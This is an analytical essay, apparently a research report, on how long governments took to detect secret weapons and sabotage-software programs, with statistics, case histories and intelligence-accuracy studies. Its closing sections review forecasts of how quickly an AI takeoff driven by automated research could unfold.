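Lags this varied are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where going from one year to two counts the same as going from four to eight. Sixteen cases have a program lag for a government. The next table sorts them by kind of evidence and gives each lag in years. Where the lag is a range, the table uses the middle, and where only a limit is known, it uses the limit. The lag for the Soviet germ program runs from its expansion in 1971 to the first formal finding, and the lag for the Iraqi one is counted from that program's restart.

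In seven of the cases, the last two columns measure the lag from a later date, when construction, delivery or installation began or full approval was given. For Dimona, for example, they measure it from the start of excavation instead of Ben-Gurion's order.

| Group | Years from the first decision | Median (range) | Years from the later start | Median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and flights | Soviet bomb 1.3, Chinese bomb 5.0 | 3.2 (1.3–5.0) | Unchanged | 3.2 (1.3–5.0) |
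| Plants and missile sites | Cuba 0.4, Natanz 1.5, Yongbyon 1.6, Dimona 5.5, Al Kibar 5.8, Fordow 6.5, V-2 7.0, Iraqi enrichment 9.0 | 5.7 (0.4–9.0) | Cuba 0.1, Fordow 2.2, Dimona 2.5, others unchanged | 2.4 (0.1–9.0) |
| Insiders and captured evidence | British bomb 2.3, Iraqi germ weapons 6.0, nerve agents 7.5, Soviet germ weapons 8.0 | 6.8 (2.3–8.0) | British bomb 0.8, Soviet germ weapons 6.2, others unchanged | 6.1 (0.8–7.5) |
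| Software | SolarWinds 1.6, Stuxnet 4.6 | 3.1 (1.6–4.6) | SolarWinds 0.8, Stuxnet 2.8 | 1.8 (0.8–2.8) |

If the lags clustered by signature, the groups would differ a lot from one another and the cases within each group would be alike. The test measures what share of all the variation lies between the groups:

1. Take the base-10 logarithm of each lag and round it to two decimals. Dimona's 5.5 years becomes 0.74, and Cuba's 0.4 becomes −0.40.
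2. Average the logarithms. The mean of all 16 is 0.543, and the group means, in the table's order, are 0.405, 0.511, 0.730 and 0.430.
3. Subtract the overall mean from each group's mean, square the result, multiply by the number of cases in the group and add up the four answers. This gives 0.21, the variation between groups.
4. Subtract the overall mean from each of the 16 logarithms, square the results and add them up. This gives 2.23, the total variation.
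5. Divide 0.21 by 2.23. The answer is about 9 per cent.

Randomly assigning the 16 cases to groups of the same sizes would give an average share of (groups − 1) ÷ (cases − 1), or 3 ÷ 15, which is 20 per cent. The real groups explain less than that. Measuring the lags from a later starting point lowers the share to 7 per cent. Dropping Cuba, the most extreme case, raises it to 17 per cent, still below the 21 per cent expected by chance with 15 cases. Ending the Soviet germ program's lag at the exposure of the whole network and starting the Iraqi program's lag in 1974 raises the share to 21 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance with all 16 cases.

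The lags fall into two loose clusters regardless of signature, with six of 2.3 years or less and ten of 4.6 years or more. These clusters probably mean little, because Dimona, Fordow and Stuxnet move from the long cluster to the short one if the clock starts later. The later start also cuts the median of all 16 lags by about half, from 5.3 years to 2.7.

The result is different on the capability clock. It has eighteen usable lags, counting the two Indian tests separately and using Dimona's reactor instead of its bomb. Some lags are negative and so have no logarithm, so this test uses ranks, and tied cases share the average of their ranks. Dimona, Fordow and the British bomb tie for the lowest place at about minus three years. The rest, from lowest to highest, are Natanz, Al Kibar, Cuba, the Chinese and Indian tests (which also tie), Yongbyon, the Soviet bomb, the R-7, Iraq's germ weapons,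 the Chinese glider, the V-2, SolarWinds, nerve agents and Stuxnet.

| Group | Cases | Median capability lag | Range | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and missile sites | 7 | Slightly negative | −3 years to 8 months | 6.3 |
| Tests and flights | 6 | Under two weeks | 10 hours to 81 days | 10.2 |
| Insiders and captured evidence | 3 | At most 2 months | −3 to 3 years | 10.7 |
| Software | 2 | 2.7 years | 10 months to 4½ years | 17.0 |

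Applied to the ranks, the same calculation attributes 40 per cent of the variation to differences between the groups, compared with the 18 per cent expected on average by chance. The Kruskal–Wallis test, a standard test for ranked data, gives an estimate of about one in twelve for the chance that random groups would differ at least this much. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a reactor takes years to build in the open, while sabotage software starts working in secret.

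Part of the pattern comes from the definitions, though. A lag measured from a test to the recognition of that test cannot be negative. Also, one result with odds of one in twelve is not very surprising among three statistical tests.

Sixteen cases were also too few to reveal a moderate difference in program lags between groups. Group membership would have had to explain about 47 per cent of the variation to pass a conventional significance test, and two of the groups have only two members. The 16 are not a random sample of all secret programs, but even if they were, the true median could lie between about 1.6 and 7 years.

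### The programs that are missing

The sample leaves out every program that nobody has found. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that even developing countries may now be able to enrich uranium with basic centrifuges of a 1960s design. Such a plant could stay hidden for decades and never appear in a table like this one.

Some undetected programs become known later, through archives or confessions, and count as censored cases. Survival analysis, the method used to estimate how long software flaws stay secret, can include them. Suppose six programs start on the same day. A government finds four of them, after one, two, five and seven years. The fifth closes undetected after three years, and the sixth is still undetected after twelve, when the record ends.

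| Year | Programs running undetected until then | What happens | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | One found | 5/6 = 83% |
| 2 | 5 | One found | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 3 | 4 | One closes undetected | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | One found | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 7 | 2 | One found | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |
| 12 | 1 | Record stops | 22% |

The share still undetected first falls below half in year five, so the median lag is five years. Using only the four detected programs would give a median of 3.5 years. The program that closed in year three counts as undetected while it ran and then drops out of the calculation, so no one has to guess when the government would have found it.

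The calculation assumes that programs which closed undetected were no harder to find than the rest, which is doubtful. It also can't account for programs that remain completely unknown. The real record has at least one censored case, since the West German service still lacked proof of Israeli weapons after 18 years. Iran may be another, if it never noticed fast16.

Two other biases make governments look slower than they are. One is that inquiries, memoirs and historians focus on failures more than on agencies that quietly get something right. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher writing for Good Authority, points out that legislative inquiries and news investigations "expose assessment failures rather than the baseline of competence".

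Governments also keep their successes secret, often to protect the source. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) describes a project that compiled histories of eight nuclear and rocket programs from open sources and former officials. The histories of Libya and Israel had been published by the time the article came out, but the others, including those of Taiwan and South Korea, were still in security review. In both Taiwan and South Korea, the White House acted on early evidence and stopped weapons work. Neither country is in the table above, and including them would probably have shortened its response lags. Records can also be missing the details readers most want. The Wilson Center's researcher found a British register of reports on nuclear programs with several titles blacked out, and suspected that most of them concerned Israel.

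Unknown programs would lengthen the typical lag and hidden successes would shorten it. Nobody can say which effect is larger.

### How often the estimates were right

Political scientists have more often studied the accuracy of estimates of foreign nuclear programs than the detection lag. The two are related, but an agency can find a program early and still misjudge it, as American analysts did when they expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, and Truman thought it would never build a bomb.

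Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) covers American estimates of 17 nuclear programs over six decades. It found that American agencies had overestimated nine programs, underestimated five (those of the Soviet Union, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea, and Iraq before the 1991 war) and judged only three correctly (those of China, Pakistan and Brazil). A conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 countries and also found that overestimates were the most common result. Montgomery and Mount tested twelve explanations for the errors and found the most consistent support for two: American policy towards a country created blind spots in how agencies collected and read evidence, and analysts misjudged what the other government wanted or how determined it was.

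Their scoring is strict enough to count as errors two forecasts that would have been useful to a president. They counted a 1959 estimate as an overestimate because it said France could test a bomb by that November, and France tested one three months later. They counted the August 1964 estimate on China as an underestimate, although it allowed for a test before the end of the year and missed the date by only about ten weeks.

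People can also conclude too early that a government has overestimated a weapons program. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reported in 2010 that Montgomery doubted American claims that North Korea had a developed enrichment program. That November, Hecker visited the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. The hall was too new to prove the older claims right, but it made them much more plausible.

Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the direction of error, finding that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He used archives and declassification requests to compare American, British, West German and East German estimates during the Cold War. American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, with the American ones slightly more accurate, while the two German services were wrong about half the time. Agencies did worse on large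 and complex programs, on those that also produced nuclear energy and, to his surprise, on those that relied heavily on imports.

The studies probably disagree mostly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount give one verdict for each program, and all their cases are countries that wanted a bomb. Bollfrass counts estimates, and if many of them concerned countries that didn't want one, an agency could be right most of the time just by saying so. It could still have been slow to detect the few programs that mattered. The studies also cover different periods, since two of the nine overestimates, those of Germany and France, concern programs that began before the 1960s. Miller's study of American forecasts found that false alarms fell sharply after 1958 (figures in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*).

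Underestimates and late responses do not always go together either. Montgomery and Mount list Taiwan and South Korea as underestimated, but Sokolski says Washington acted early in both cases. He found that American officials who failed to act had rarely lacked timely intelligence. They understood the progress of Pakistan's program well, for example, but had other priorities.

### The false alarm over Iraq

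A false alarm has no detection lag, because there is no program to detect, so tables of lags leave out the harm it does. Iraq in 2003 is the most damaging example. Besides making mistaken claims about germ weapons, American agencies judged in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Part of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges but which turned out to be for ordinary artillery rockets. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Middle East, 1945-2009*, all the estimate's major conclusions were wrong.

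Analysts had reasons to lean towards the worst case. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its Soviet analysis, explains that they feared an underestimate could bring disaster and saw an overestimate as extra insurance. Overconfidence may have made this tendency worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they share the general public's biases in judging uncertainty, despite strong incentives to be accurate.

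The United States and its allies invaded Iraq as a precaution in March 2003, and the war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that Israeli intelligence had fully agreed with the American and British estimates, and that the retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom had called for an inquiry into its performance. Brom argued that the Israeli agencies habitually assumed the worst and had failed to see that Saddam Hussein mainly wanted to survive.

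The mistake also made the next warning harder to believe. Cullen Nutt's *Proof of the Bomb* (2019) argues that the error over Iraq led American analysts to demand more proof about Syria in 2007. Some outsiders doubted the Syrian reactor even after Israel had bombed it. Commentary's *Fool Me Once* quotes a February 2008 article in which the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that officials knew of no solid evidence of a Syrian nuclear weapons program. In the same article, Hersh suggested that Israel might have bypassed the agencies' usual checks, as others had before the Iraq war.

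A government can nearly always shorten its detection lag by accepting weaker evidence, but it will then have more false alarms. How serious these are depends on how the government responds to them. False alerts were common on the American network that detected the first Soviet bomb, but each one led only to some extra laboratory work and perhaps a few more flights.

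## What shortened the lags, and what lengthened them

Governments usually took longer to get the first evidence of a program than to work out what that evidence meant. The first wait is the program lag minus the processing lag, and ten of the earlier cases have both figures.

| Case | Wait for the first signal | From first signal to recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Cuba | 120 days | 25 days |
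| Natanz | Up to 2 years | 6 months |
| SolarWinds | 8–17 months | 6½ months |
| British bomb project, seen from Moscow | 17 months | 6–12 months |
| Yongbyon hall | Up to 5 months | 14–19 months |
| Dimona | 2¼–4½ years | 18–31 months |
| V-2 | 3–4 years | 3½ years |
| German nerve agents | About 6 years | 23 months |
| Soviet germ weapons (one site) | About 7 years | 10–11 months |
| Al Kibar | None | 5–6½ years |

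The first wait was probably longer than the second in six of the ten cases: Cuba, SolarWinds, the British bomb, Dimona, the nerve agents and the Soviet germ weapons. The two waits overlap, because analysts keep collecting evidence while they interpret what they have. In the Al Kibar case, the first signal was news of dealings between Syrians and North Koreans, and the Americans needed several more years just to find the building.

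### Getting evidence sooner

A sensor shortens the detection lag only if it is already running when the event happens. The US Air Force began routine flights with filter papers, which catch radioactive debris, only a few months before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. If the flights had started half a year later, they would have missed the debris from that test.

Sensors help much less in judging what a government intends. The United States introduced its Corona spy satellites in 1959, and the political scientist Nicholas Miller checked whether they had improved American forecasts of which countries would seek nuclear weapons. According to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, analysts had assessed two of Corona's nuclear targets both before and after 1958. Their forecasts became more accurate for China and less accurate for Israel.

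Human sources can explain what a building or a shipment is for. British and American intelligence had followed A. Q. Khan's smuggling network since at least 1996, according to *Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019), a review of Cullen Nutt's *Proof of the Bomb*, and had cultivated sources who knew about both the network and its customer Libya. In October 2003 this work led to the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuges to Tripoli, and in December Muammar Gaddafi agreed to dismantle his nuclear program. Israeli intelligence did not know that Libya had an active program until the agreement became public. But a source can also lie, and a government that has nobody else to check the story against may believe it, as happened with Curveball's invented germ laboratories.

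Khan's sales exposed Libya's program because Libya had bought it from him, but programs that rely on imports are not generally easier to judge. Bollfrass points out in Good Authority that British and American intelligence watched Khan import goods at the start of his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. This may be partly because knowing what a country has bought does not show how well its engineers can use it.

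Commercial satellite pictures let many more people join the search, and anyone can publish them without exposing a secret source. Outside researchers used them to find the Chinese silo fields, helped by a pattern they could recognise. Without a pattern or a tip, people may overlook a site in a picture for years. Pictures from June 2004 showed covered tunnel entrances at Fordow, but no outside researcher is known to have identified the site before it became public in 2009.

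Allies can fill gaps in each other's evidence. Bakich writes that in 2007 Israel's intelligence agency, Mossad, gave the CIA photographs from inside Al Kibar that overturned the American view that Syria was not pursuing nuclear weapons. But allies also keep secrets from each other. According to Cohen and Burr, some British officials wanted to tell the United States about the heavy water for Dimona, but Britain never did.

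### Inspection powers after Iraq

Before 1991, international inspectors in Iraq failed to discover its secret enrichment program, although parts of it were at sites they visited. After the Gulf War they returned with far greater powers and a new technique. They could not take their usual samples from a bombed nuclear facility, so they wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels, according to the IAEA. The dust contained uranium so depleted that it could only have come from electromagnetic separation, a method nobody was known to be using any more.

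This technique, environmental sampling, relies on the particles that nuclear work scatters, which are very hard to clean up. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) describes the steps. An inspector wipes surfaces with cotton cloths, about 10 centimetres square, from a kit packed in a clean room to keep stray uranium off them. A laboratory first screens the cloths for radiation. It can then fire a beam of ions at the particles and count the atoms of uranium-235 and uranium-238 that come off. The ratio shows how enriched each particle is, so a few highly enriched ones stand out among thousands from ordinary reactor fuel.

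The amount of americium-241 in a plutonium particle shows when the plutonium was last purified, because some of the plutonium decays into americium and purification removes it. Inspectors can also use this date to catch a plant that has been separating plutonium when it was supposed to be closed. To guard against false alarms, the agency mixes blank and deliberately contaminated cloths in with the real ones without telling the laboratories which are which.

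The IAEA introduced regular environmental sampling in 1996. On 15 May 1997 it adopted the model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as a response to the Iraqi and North Korean programs. Under the protocol, inspectors can usually visit a location on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already inspecting the site it belongs to, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). They can examine records, look around and take samples.

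On 30 June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states (IAEA, 2025). Even in those states, inspectors can take years to conclude that there is no undeclared nuclear material. By 2026 they had reached that conclusion for 75 states and were still evaluating 63 others, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement Agenda Item 5c Safeguards* (2026).

There is some evidence that inspections help intelligence agencies too. Bollfrass found that stricter inspection rules tended to go with more accurate assessments, probably because secret work is harder to hide when inspectors are around, even if they only check open facilities.

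However, a government can limit what inspectors see. American scientists who visited Dimona on 30 January 1965 saw disorganisation and low morale but found no weapons work (Jewish Virtual Library). In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel "either has or is about to complete" a plant there for separating plutonium. State Department analysts thought some of this plausible and urged the next team to look into it, as Burr and Cohen recount. The team that went in April missed the plant. These visitors had less power than inspectors have under the protocol, but a government can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did on 23 February 2021 (ABC 17 News).

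Sampling also works best when inspectors already know where to go. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, concluded in 1995 that sampling could "greatly increase" the chance of detecting secret work at known sites, but was somewhat less optimistic about finding unknown ones. The Washington Institute estimates that air and soil samples can reveal a small enrichment plant from at most about 30 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers roughly 2,800 square kilometres, and Iran's area is about 1.65 million, so inspectors would need at least 580 sampling points to cover the country once.

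### Understanding the evidence sooner

Spies seldom understand what they have found, so they need specialists to interpret it. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the American search for a German atomic bomb, remarked that "a Mata Hari with a Ph.D. in physics is rare". When nuclear experts at the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission received the embassy's August 1960 report on Dimona, they realised they had missed earlier clues and began looking harder. But specialists can also be too sure of what they know. British chemical weapons experts had a German prisoner's description of a nerve agent in 1943 and did not follow it up.

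Outsiders are less likely to share an agency's assumptions. In 1945 several American scientists and diplomats predicted that the Soviet Union could test a bomb by 1949, which proved much more accurate than the agencies' forecast. But Yusuf (2009) found in *Predicting Proliferation* that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons, and that independent experts' forecasts were worse than the agencies'.

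A government that already suspects a program needs less evidence to recognise it. Nutt explains American caution over Syria by arguing more broadly that an agency's last big mistake determines how much proof it wants. It judges quickly if it has just missed a threat and waits if it has just raised a false alarm. Al Kibar is good evidence for this because the American and Israeli agencies had very similar information before 2007. Israel had recently missed the Libyan program and suspected Syria early, while the Americans waited for photographs even though Vice President Dick Cheney kept pressing them.

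Bakich raises a case that Nutt's theory does not explain. Under that theory, American intelligence should have been quick to believe reports linking Iraq to al-Qaeda after failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its analysts stayed sceptical, while political and defence officials believed the reports.

Sometimes one person sees what the evidence means and has to persuade everyone else. R. V. Jones succeeded with the V-2 because he could put his case directly to the War Cabinet's Defence Committee. John McCone ran the CIA in 1962 and so had even better access, but he could not persuade his own analysts about Cuba.

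### Whether American analysts learned from their mistakes

Agencies may also improve by studying their errors. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, tested this on close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. He counted an assessment as right if it gave odds above 50 per cent to something that happened in the period covered, normally ten years, or odds below 50 per cent to something that did not. He excluded another 54 assessments because words such as "might" made them too vague to check.

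Judging forecasters' accuracy requires a large sample of forecasts, because a single one proves little. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives the example of a general who says there is a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have misjudged the odds or may just have been unlucky. The CIA's estimators had trouble measuring their accuracy. One admitted that he usually gave a "vague and unconvincing" answer when trainees asked how accurate the estimates were (Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*).

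Miller found that almost 80 per cent of the testable assessments were right. The share was 39 per cent in 1957 and 56 per cent in 1958, but rose to 92 per cent in 1960 and was above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. In the 1950s analysts wrongly expected seven countries, including Canada, Sweden and Japan, to pursue nuclear weapons. The improvement seems to have lasted, because a similar estimate from 1974 was 89 per cent right.

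Miller attributes the improvement to learning from these early failures, partly because the other explanations fit poorly. Accuracy had risen before President Kennedy took office and made nuclear proliferation a higher priority. The forecasts improved for the European countries and Japan, which were not Corona's focus. New staff are not an obvious cause either, because the board that supervised the estimates had the same share of long-serving members in 1960 as in 1958. The CIA did review its own work, since *Learning to Predict Proliferation* cites a 1960 study by the agency of how well its 1958 estimate had held up.

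This is reasonable evidence of learning, but it is weaker than it looks because 40 of the 199 assessments are about West Germany and Japan. If analysts changed their minds once about each country and then repeated themselves, the sample would count the same insight many times.

The study also measures how accurate forecasts were, not how quickly agencies detected weapons programmes. A forecast that a country will want a bomb within ten years can be right even if nobody has noticed the reactor it is already building. Analysts got 82 per cent of their assessments of Israel right, but in the same years American agencies lost track of the separation plant at Dimona. Better forecasts could shorten detection lags, because an agency that correctly suspects a country is likely to look there first.

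### Houghton's case for central control

In *The Nuclear Spies* (2019), the historian Vince Houghton argues that American atomic intelligence worked better when one office ran it. General Leslie Groves took control of it in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project. His Alsos teams of soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies into Europe, tracked down German physicists and their papers, and established that Germany was not close to building a bomb. After the war this system broke up. The new CIA had little authority over military intelligence, and the United States failed to predict the Soviet test of 1949.

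In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues praise the book's history but reject its explanation. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Alsos teams could question German scientists because the Allies had invaded the countries where they worked. No reorganisation in Washington could have given anyone the same access to Soviet scientists.

Joshua Rovner doubts that the wartime effort was such a success. Groves and others repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no serious bomb program. When German scientists published work on subjects that the United States censored, American officials thought it was a trick. British codebreakers, whose job was much broader, read thousands of German messages and found no compelling evidence of a bomb. They may have understood the truth months before the Alsos teams found convincing documents in Strasbourg in November 1944.

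Rovner adds that central control would have helped against the Soviet Union only if parts of the government had already held better estimates, and he finds no sign that any did. A powerful intelligence chief might just have made the mistaken view harder to change. Nancy Gallagher argues that Groves and his allies kept up the belief in Soviet backwardness because it supported their policies, and shut out scientists who disagreed.

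These objections are convincing for 1949, but Dimona fits Rovner's condition well, because useful information was scattered among different offices. One clue was misfiled and another stayed with mid-level diplomats. Even in that case, the joint committee that pooled nuclear intelligence could not help until the reports reached it.

### What made the lags longer

Deception gained Israel time at Dimona, though the lies were not very consistent. Murat Williams, who had been the American embassy's second-ranking diplomat, later recalled that Israelis had told him and his colleagues that the site was a textile factory, a metallurgical research centre, a weather installation and part of a new university. One official was closer to the truth when he said it was a military installation and that the Americans should ask their military attaché to look into it. The contradictions might have been a clue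 if somebody had compared these answers at the time.

Analysts also lost time by looking for the method they expected. In 1964 American analysts thought China lacked the plutonium for a test that year, but China used uranium. Iraq chose a way of enriching uranium that others had abandoned. Lord Cherwell dismissed the V-2 because he assumed it burned solid fuel. These experts understood the science but were wrong about which method the other side chose. A correct expectation saves time, as at Natanz, where the Americans may already have known that Iran was buying centrifuges.

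The loss of expertise probably did more harm to forecasts than to detection. Gallagher blames the shortage of nuclear scientists in postwar intelligence partly on officials who distrusted anyone favouring international control of atomic energy. Despite the shortage, the United States recognised both the Soviet bomb program and the first test fairly quickly, though it mispredicted the date of the test. The case that lost expertise harmed detection is stronger for germ weapons, but it relies heavily on Davis's account of "nuclear blindness".

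Officials may also resist news they do not want. Louis Johnson, Truman's defense secretary, at first refused to believe that the radioactive particles collected in 1949 came from a Soviet bomb. His doubt caused little delay, because other officials accepted the evidence. Such reluctance has mostly delayed the response rather than the detection, as it did with Pakistan. Sokolski adds that once the programs of Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea were well under way, American officials concluded that they had no strong means of stopping them.

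Political embarrassment can make officials more willing to listen to warnings. Congress discovered that India had used American heavy water to make its 1974 nuclear device, despite the State Department's denials. That embarrassment helps explain why, later in the decade, the White House acted so early against South Korea's weapons program.

### How well the cases support each cause

The evidence is strongest that human sources shortened the lags. People on the ground or inside the program provided the first signal or the deciding evidence at Dimona, in Cuba, in Libya, in the Soviet germ program and in Moscow's spying on the British bomb. These cases involve different weapons and governments, so the pattern is unlikely to reflect one agency's habits. The evidence that fixed expectations caused delay is also fairly good, because it too comes from different weapons and governments. Sensors already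 in place clearly helped detect nuclear tests, but there is less evidence that they helped detect hidden plants.

Other explanations depend on very few cases. Houghton compares two programs that differed in many ways besides how the Americans organised their intelligence. Nutt compares two countries' judgements of two programs. None of the cases here shows the Additional Protocol exposing a hidden plant. Discoveries from commercial satellite pictures shortened the public's lag but may not have shortened any government's.

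In most cases, several causes also affected the lag at once. At Natanz the Americans had purchasing records, satellite pictures of two enormous pits and possibly a source in Khan's network, and nobody can say which saved the most time. Al Kibar comes closest to a fair test, because two countries' agencies judged much the same evidence.

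## How long an AI takeoff might last

Most forecasters who expect an AI takeoff think it would last between a few months and a few years. Others expect AI to change the world over decades. The two groups disagree partly about how fast AI can improve and partly about which events mark the start and end of a takeoff. The detection lag for Dimona similarly depends on whether one counts from Ben-Gurion's order or from the first digging.

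### How AI could speed up AI research

AI companies improve their models mainly by training them with more computing power, or compute, and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. People used to do nearly all the research behind those algorithms. If AI systems do it instead, a company can run many copies of each improved model at once, and they can help produce the next one sooner.

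This feedback loop keeps speeding up only if new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. Researchers describe this with a number called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, every doubling of the total research effort doubles efficiency twice. Suppose AI running on a fixed stock of chips does all the research, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research it does. Each new doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as much AI is working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

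With r at 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took a month, all the later ones together would take less than two and a half months more. With r at 1.2, they would take about eight months. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and progress gradually slows. Fairly small differences in r therefore separate an explosion from what Davidson calls a fizzle. Even in an explosion, the doublings would not continue forever, because software must reach a limit somewhere.

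### What could slow the loop

Compute is probably the strongest brake, because researchers need it to test their ideas and chip factories cannot expand as fast as software can improve. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

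Labour here includes the work of AI systems. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. A thousand times as much labour with the same compute would make progress about 45 times as fast. Even this estimate may be too high, because the equation assumes that extra labour can make up for a lack of compute no matter how unbalanced the two become. If nothing can replace experiments, adding researchers would soon stop speeding up progress.

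Fixed compute also makes an explosion harder to start. Under this equation, doubling AI's efficiency speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, so r in the calculation above would have to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1 for each doubling to take less time than the last.

Experiments take time as well as compute. A large training run can last for months, and adding researchers does not shorten it. A company could finish sooner by learning from smaller runs or using more efficient algorithms, but it would give up some of the capability a full-length run would have added.

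Diminishing returns may also be worse than past data suggest. Some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and companies have been making their runs larger every year. In a takeoff driven by software alone, compute would barely grow, so those extra savings would not appear. In an example Davidson invented, a company's new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's at this year's scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. He thinks the real bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. He is guessing about how they measure it, though, and asks them to publish the data.

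### Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured a takeoff from when a machine roughly matched human general intelligence to when it was far more capable than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed would depend on the effort put into improving the machine, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it was to improve. Large training runs now take months, so a takeoff lasting days looks less plausible than it may have in 2014, unless an AI could improve itself without such runs.

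Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff by its effect on the economy in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in the world economy. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somewhat weaker AI would already be very useful before the strongest AI arrived. If companies cannot put the weaker systems to use quickly, a takeoff might be well under way in laboratories before it shows much in the economy.

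In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years. He gave a 10 per cent chance of less than three months and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years. He expected AI to surpass humans by a wide margin within about a year of being able to do all cognitive work.

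The result depends most on how much harder the second milestone is to reach than the first. Davidson's best guess was that the second would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He also starts measuring much earlier than Bostrom does. Most of Davidson's three years would pass before a machine matched human general intelligence, so his takeoff can look slower than Bostrom's even if both describe the same events.

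### A software explosion and the AI 2027 scenario

In 2025 Davidson and others at Forethought, a research organisation, studied what would happen if AI took over AI research completely and the supply of chips stayed the same. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that improvements in AI might well speed up research enough to overcome diminishing returns. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time.

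Davidson and Houlden start timing when AI research is fully automated and the feedback loop is already at full strength. They measure how much progress fits into a year, rather than how long AI takes to become superintelligent, so they don't have to define superintelligence. Their estimate depends most on the value of r, and they had to guess how r would change as AI approached the limits of its hardware.

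*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a better-known account from the same year, describes month by month how a fictional company might automate its research. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the scenario's takeoff runs from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The scenario follows one detailed path, so it gives no range. Its central assumption is that AI which can do all the programming will soon learn to choose good experiments too.

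Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They calculated that at that pace the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, about a year and a half. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Both calculations only lengthen the scenario's timeline, and they cannot show whether its later steps would follow from the earlier ones.

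### How fast AI is improving now

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically estimated more. This makes a takeoff driven by software more plausible, because it shows that a company can make large gains without enormous new training runs. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the gains may still depend on having plenty of it for experiments.

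Outside researchers disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold, based on data from 2012 to 2023, and estimates 16- to 60-fold for more recent models. The largest figures measure how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls, and matching an earlier model may be easier than reaching a new level of ability.

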